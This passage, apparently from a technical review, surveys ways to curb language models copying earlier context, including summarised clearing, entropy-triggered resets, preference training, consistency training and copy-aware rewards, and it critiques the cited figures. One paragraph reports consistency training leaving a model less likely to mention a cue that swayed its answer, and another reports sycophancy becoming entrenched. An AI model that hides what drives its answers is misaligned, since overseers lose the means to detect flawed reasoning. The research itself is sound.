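In the version with summaries, the model summarises the history before each clearing, and the summaries stay in the context. Both versions delete old rounds at the same points, so their nearly equal averages for Qwen3-8B suggest that most of the benefit comes from the deletion. Still, adding summaries raised the score on the household tasks from 67.7 to 71.0 and lowered it in the maze from 83.0 to 78.0. Wan and colleagues chose a summariser about the same size as the agent, and a stronger one might have helped more.

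A summary can also preserve a mistake. Wan and colleagues read the summaries from 15 failed web searches. Two thirds presented something uncertain as definite, and nearly half left out a line of search that had already failed. One summary named *Savannah* as the television series that matched the user's criteria, then noted that nothing confirmed one of the required actors. The researchers did not check successful searches for the same faults, so these figures don't show how often the faults cause failure.

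When the research model had only summaries after each clearing, it answered before reaching the step limit in 63.7% of cases, and 37.4% of those answers were right. Without summaries, it answered early in 29.3% of cases, and 56.0% of those answers were right. Wan and colleagues see this as overconfidence, but accuracy may have been lower with summaries because the extra early answers included harder cases. Out of 100 cases, the model gave about 24 correct early answers with summaries and 16 without. The overall score was also slightly higher with summaries (27.7 against 25.0), though that difference is within the margin of error.

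### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

Clearing on a fixed schedule can interrupt a conversation that is going well. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, instead reset the conversation when the model suddenly becomes less certain of its words. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If P(v) is the probability of each possible next token v, then:

- H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. The software averages this over all the tokens in a reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold since the previous reply, it does the following:

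1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
2. A new conversation begins with that prompt, and the model answers it.
3. The user continues from there.

Khalid and colleagues tested this on tasks from Laban and colleagues in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it got with all the pieces in one message. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn gave an average of only 57.4.

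The resets cannot explain all of that gain. GPT-4o reset about once every 51 messages, and a conversation had about six messages, so at most about 12% of conversations included a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a perfect score, the average would have risen by about 12 points, not 24. Khalid and colleagues took the starting score from Laban and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the ordinary conversations, so other differences between the two experiments may account for the rest.

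In a comparison of reset methods on Llama 3.1 8B, resets triggered by uncertainty raised the score on calls to software tools by 12.5 points. Resets at random times raised it by 4.5 points, and resets every five messages by 8.5, although both methods used more resets. The timing of resets therefore seems to matter, but each of these tests used only 50 questions.

Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of copying. A model may repeat an earlier mistake with little uncertainty, as GPT-4o-mini seemed to do when it gave nearly the same wrong stock total three times. The rewritten prompt also leaves out everything the assistant wrote. This works for staged tasks, but it means that after a reset the model could not fix "the second reference" in a list it had supplied earlier. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

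### Training a model to prefer actions chosen with less history

Deleting turns leaves the model itself unchanged. Wan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to resist its history, without telling it which actions were right:

1. At a given point in a task, the model chooses one action with its full history in view and another with only the latest six rounds.
2. The agent carries out the full-history action, so the task continues along the path that probably has more inertia.
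3. If the two actions differ, and the task has gone on for at least 20 steps, they become a training pair, with the short-history action marked as better.

The training uses direct preference optimization, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. If C is the short history, a_s and a_l are the short-history and full-history actions, π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy, then the loss is:

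- L = −log σ(β log[π(a_s | C) / π₀(a_s | C)] − β log[π(a_l | C) / π₀(a_l | C)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.01, sets the scale. The loss falls as a_s becomes more likely than it was before training and a_l becomes less likely. For example, if the probability of a_s doubles and that of a_l halves, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.686.

Qwen3-8B's average rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with its full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with clearing. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, moving from 48.3 to 47.9 with its full history and from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing. Wan and colleagues think Qwen3-8B had more to gain because it had more inertia. In a crafting game, it repeated its last action 28% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama. The training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, so the gains may be smaller in other environments. Scores on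 two general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same.

The method assumes that the action chosen with less history is better. If the full-history action was better because the agent remembered a locked door from ten rounds earlier, the training still discourages it.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Bias-augmented consistency training, developed by Chua and colleagues, also trains models without correct answers. The model first answers a question from a plain prompt. The researchers then add a cue, such as a user suggesting option B, and train the model to give its original reasoning and answer. They choose the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes right.

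They trained GPT-3.5 only on suggestions from users, then tested it on new questions with eight other influences. The table shows how many percentage points more often it chose the wrong answer that an influence favoured than it did without that influence. The middle column is a control, in which GPT-3.5 trained on its own answers to plain prompts:

| Influence | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
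|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Same question earlier with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares beside the answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Bets judged by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer planted in an assistant turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Average of the eight untrained influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the effect of the other cues fell by an average of 37%. The control accounts for about a third of that average reduction. The training worked well against a mislabelled example but much less well against a planted assistant answer, which is the cue closest to ordinary answer copying. The training also reduced the share of replies that argued coherently for the biased answer from 27.2% to 15.1%.

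In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the method on newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. They also tried training the model's internal states, instead of its words, to match those from the plain prompt. Both versions made models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion, without lowering their MMLU scores. These tests did not include earlier assistant answers.

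Results from 2026 are less encouraging. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to ignore arguments for wrong answers. Afterwards, the model followed planted assistant answers more often. It was also less likely to mention a cue that had changed its answer, which makes sense because the training replies come from prompts without a cue, so a reply that mentions one never matches them. The training can therefore make a remaining shortcut harder to notice.

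Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning and looks only at how often the model gives the suggested answer. If p is that rate with the cue and p_ref is the rate without it, the reward for reply i is:

- rᵢ = −(p − p_ref)(Tᵢ − p)

Tᵢ is 1 if the reply gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With p = 40% and p_ref = 5%, a reply that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions. On average, training with this reward made both models tested less likely to follow untrained cues without making them mention those cues less. However, GPT-OSS-20B did mention the trained cue less.

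Consistency training also cannot correct a bad starting point, because it trains the model to match its own behaviour. A later comparison of these methods notes that in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), models that were already sycophantic became more so.

### When the cue was right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested what happens when the cue names the correct answer in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied four kinds of consistency training to two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered with a single letter. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, the researchers suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and correct suggestions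 lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

This follows from how the training works, because the model's own answer is the target even when the suggestion is better. Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, Gemma's own answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144, so the training taught Gemma to reject a correct suggestion on those. Gupta and colleagues tried changing the targets to account for whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both correct and incorrect suggestions.

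The protection also depended on the cue's position. All the training cues came before the question. On Llama, the version that matches internal states removed 82% of the harmful influence of cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the harmful influence of similarly strong cues placed after them. This may matter for answer copying, because when a user asks a model to reconsider, its earlier answer comes after the question and its options. Training with cues in several positions extended the protection to the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the protection at the start.

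Rewarding correct answers may preserve more of the benefit of useful cues. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the training cue is right half the time and the reward depends on whether the model's answer is correct. Always following such a cue would score 50% on two-option questions. After this training, the small model Qwen3-4B resisted wrong expert opinions better and gained more from right ones. A correct endorsement raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 84.7% before training and from 76.7% to 89.3% afterwards. However, these results concern expert opinions rather than earlier replies, and this kind of training requires questions with known answers.

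### Rewards that target copying

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, designed a reward for tasks that arrive in pieces. They selected conversations that the model handled worse than the same task in a single message, and trained it to write a better final reply. One part of the reward is for a correct answer. The other is:

- R_s = (Π π₀(mₜ | full, m₁ … mₜ₋₁))^(1/n)

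Here m₁ to mₙ are the tokens of the reply, "full" is a single message containing everything the user has said, and π₀ is the model before training. R_s is the average (geometric mean) probability that π₀ gives the reply's tokens when its input is the full message. In the snowball problem, a reply that still says "3 hours" should score low, because the model would rarely write that if its input had included the melting from the start. Chen and colleagues report that the method beat ordinary fine-tuning and that training on maths also helped with code.

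They also report that 70% to 90% of errors in such conversations came from earlier replies. GPT-4o made those judgements, and the sample included only tasks that the model solved more than 70% of the time from a single message. This excludes most problems the model finds hard, so the share among all errors is probably lower. The reward may also give a low score to a final reply that rightly builds on an earlier draft, because such a reply can look improbable given only the single message, which contains none of the assistant's replies.

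A related method concerns copying from long documents into the model's reasoning. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, found that models often fill their reasoning with passages from the input. In one case, a model that had to find the most frequent words in a text copied the text until it ran out of tokens, and never answered. Their reward is:

- R = R_acc + 0.1 × (overlap with relevant passages) − 0.3 × (overlap with irrelevant passages)

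R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in those passages. For Qwen3.5-9B with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, average scores were:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 78.5 |
| Plus a reward for relevant copying | 73.4 |
| Plus a penalty for irrelevant copying | 72.0 |
| Plus both | 81.3 |

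Penalising irrelevant copying without rewarding relevant copying made the model worse. The same could happen in conversations if developers discouraged all reuse of earlier turns. Applying the full method to dialogue would be difficult because someone would have to label which earlier turns matter for each new question. Fang and colleagues could do this automatically because they built their training questions from chosen passages.

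### Judging many items

Someone who needs a model to judge many items doesn't have to retrain it. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item. If that is too expensive, Temkit suggests mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no". The difference in cost depends on how the batch is sent. Suppose there are 50 items of 200 tokens each, the instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each verdict takes 10:

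| Arrangement | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| A fresh context for each item | 60,000 |
| One conversation, one item per turn | 317,250 |
| All items in one prompt | 11,000 |

The conversation requires the most processing because each request includes all the earlier turns again. If the software can store its work on text it has already processed, both the conversation and the fresh contexts need to process only about 11,000 new tokens. Judging items one after another in a conversation therefore saves little or no processing compared with fresh contexts, while putting all the items in one prompt saves much more.

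In a batch, one verdict can still influence the next. A random order is also easier to arrange than Temkit's suggested mix, which requires a good guess at the verdicts in advance. Random order avoids systematically favouring one group of items, but any single item may still follow an unusually good or bad one. Averaging over several random orders reduces this effect. With six orders, the single prompt uses 66,000 tokens, more than the fresh contexts.

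Temkit found that even a balanced batch can shift all the verdicts. Calibration could correct this shift, but only if it were repeated as the history grew.

Fresh contexts can also lower quality, because the model sees no other items and may have a poor sense of how strict to be. Showing the same few graded examples before every item would help, and at least expose every item to the same influence. The examples should include both verdicts. Some items also need to be judged together. A reviewer can't choose the three best essays, notice that two are nearly identical or check that two pieces of code work together by reading each one alone.
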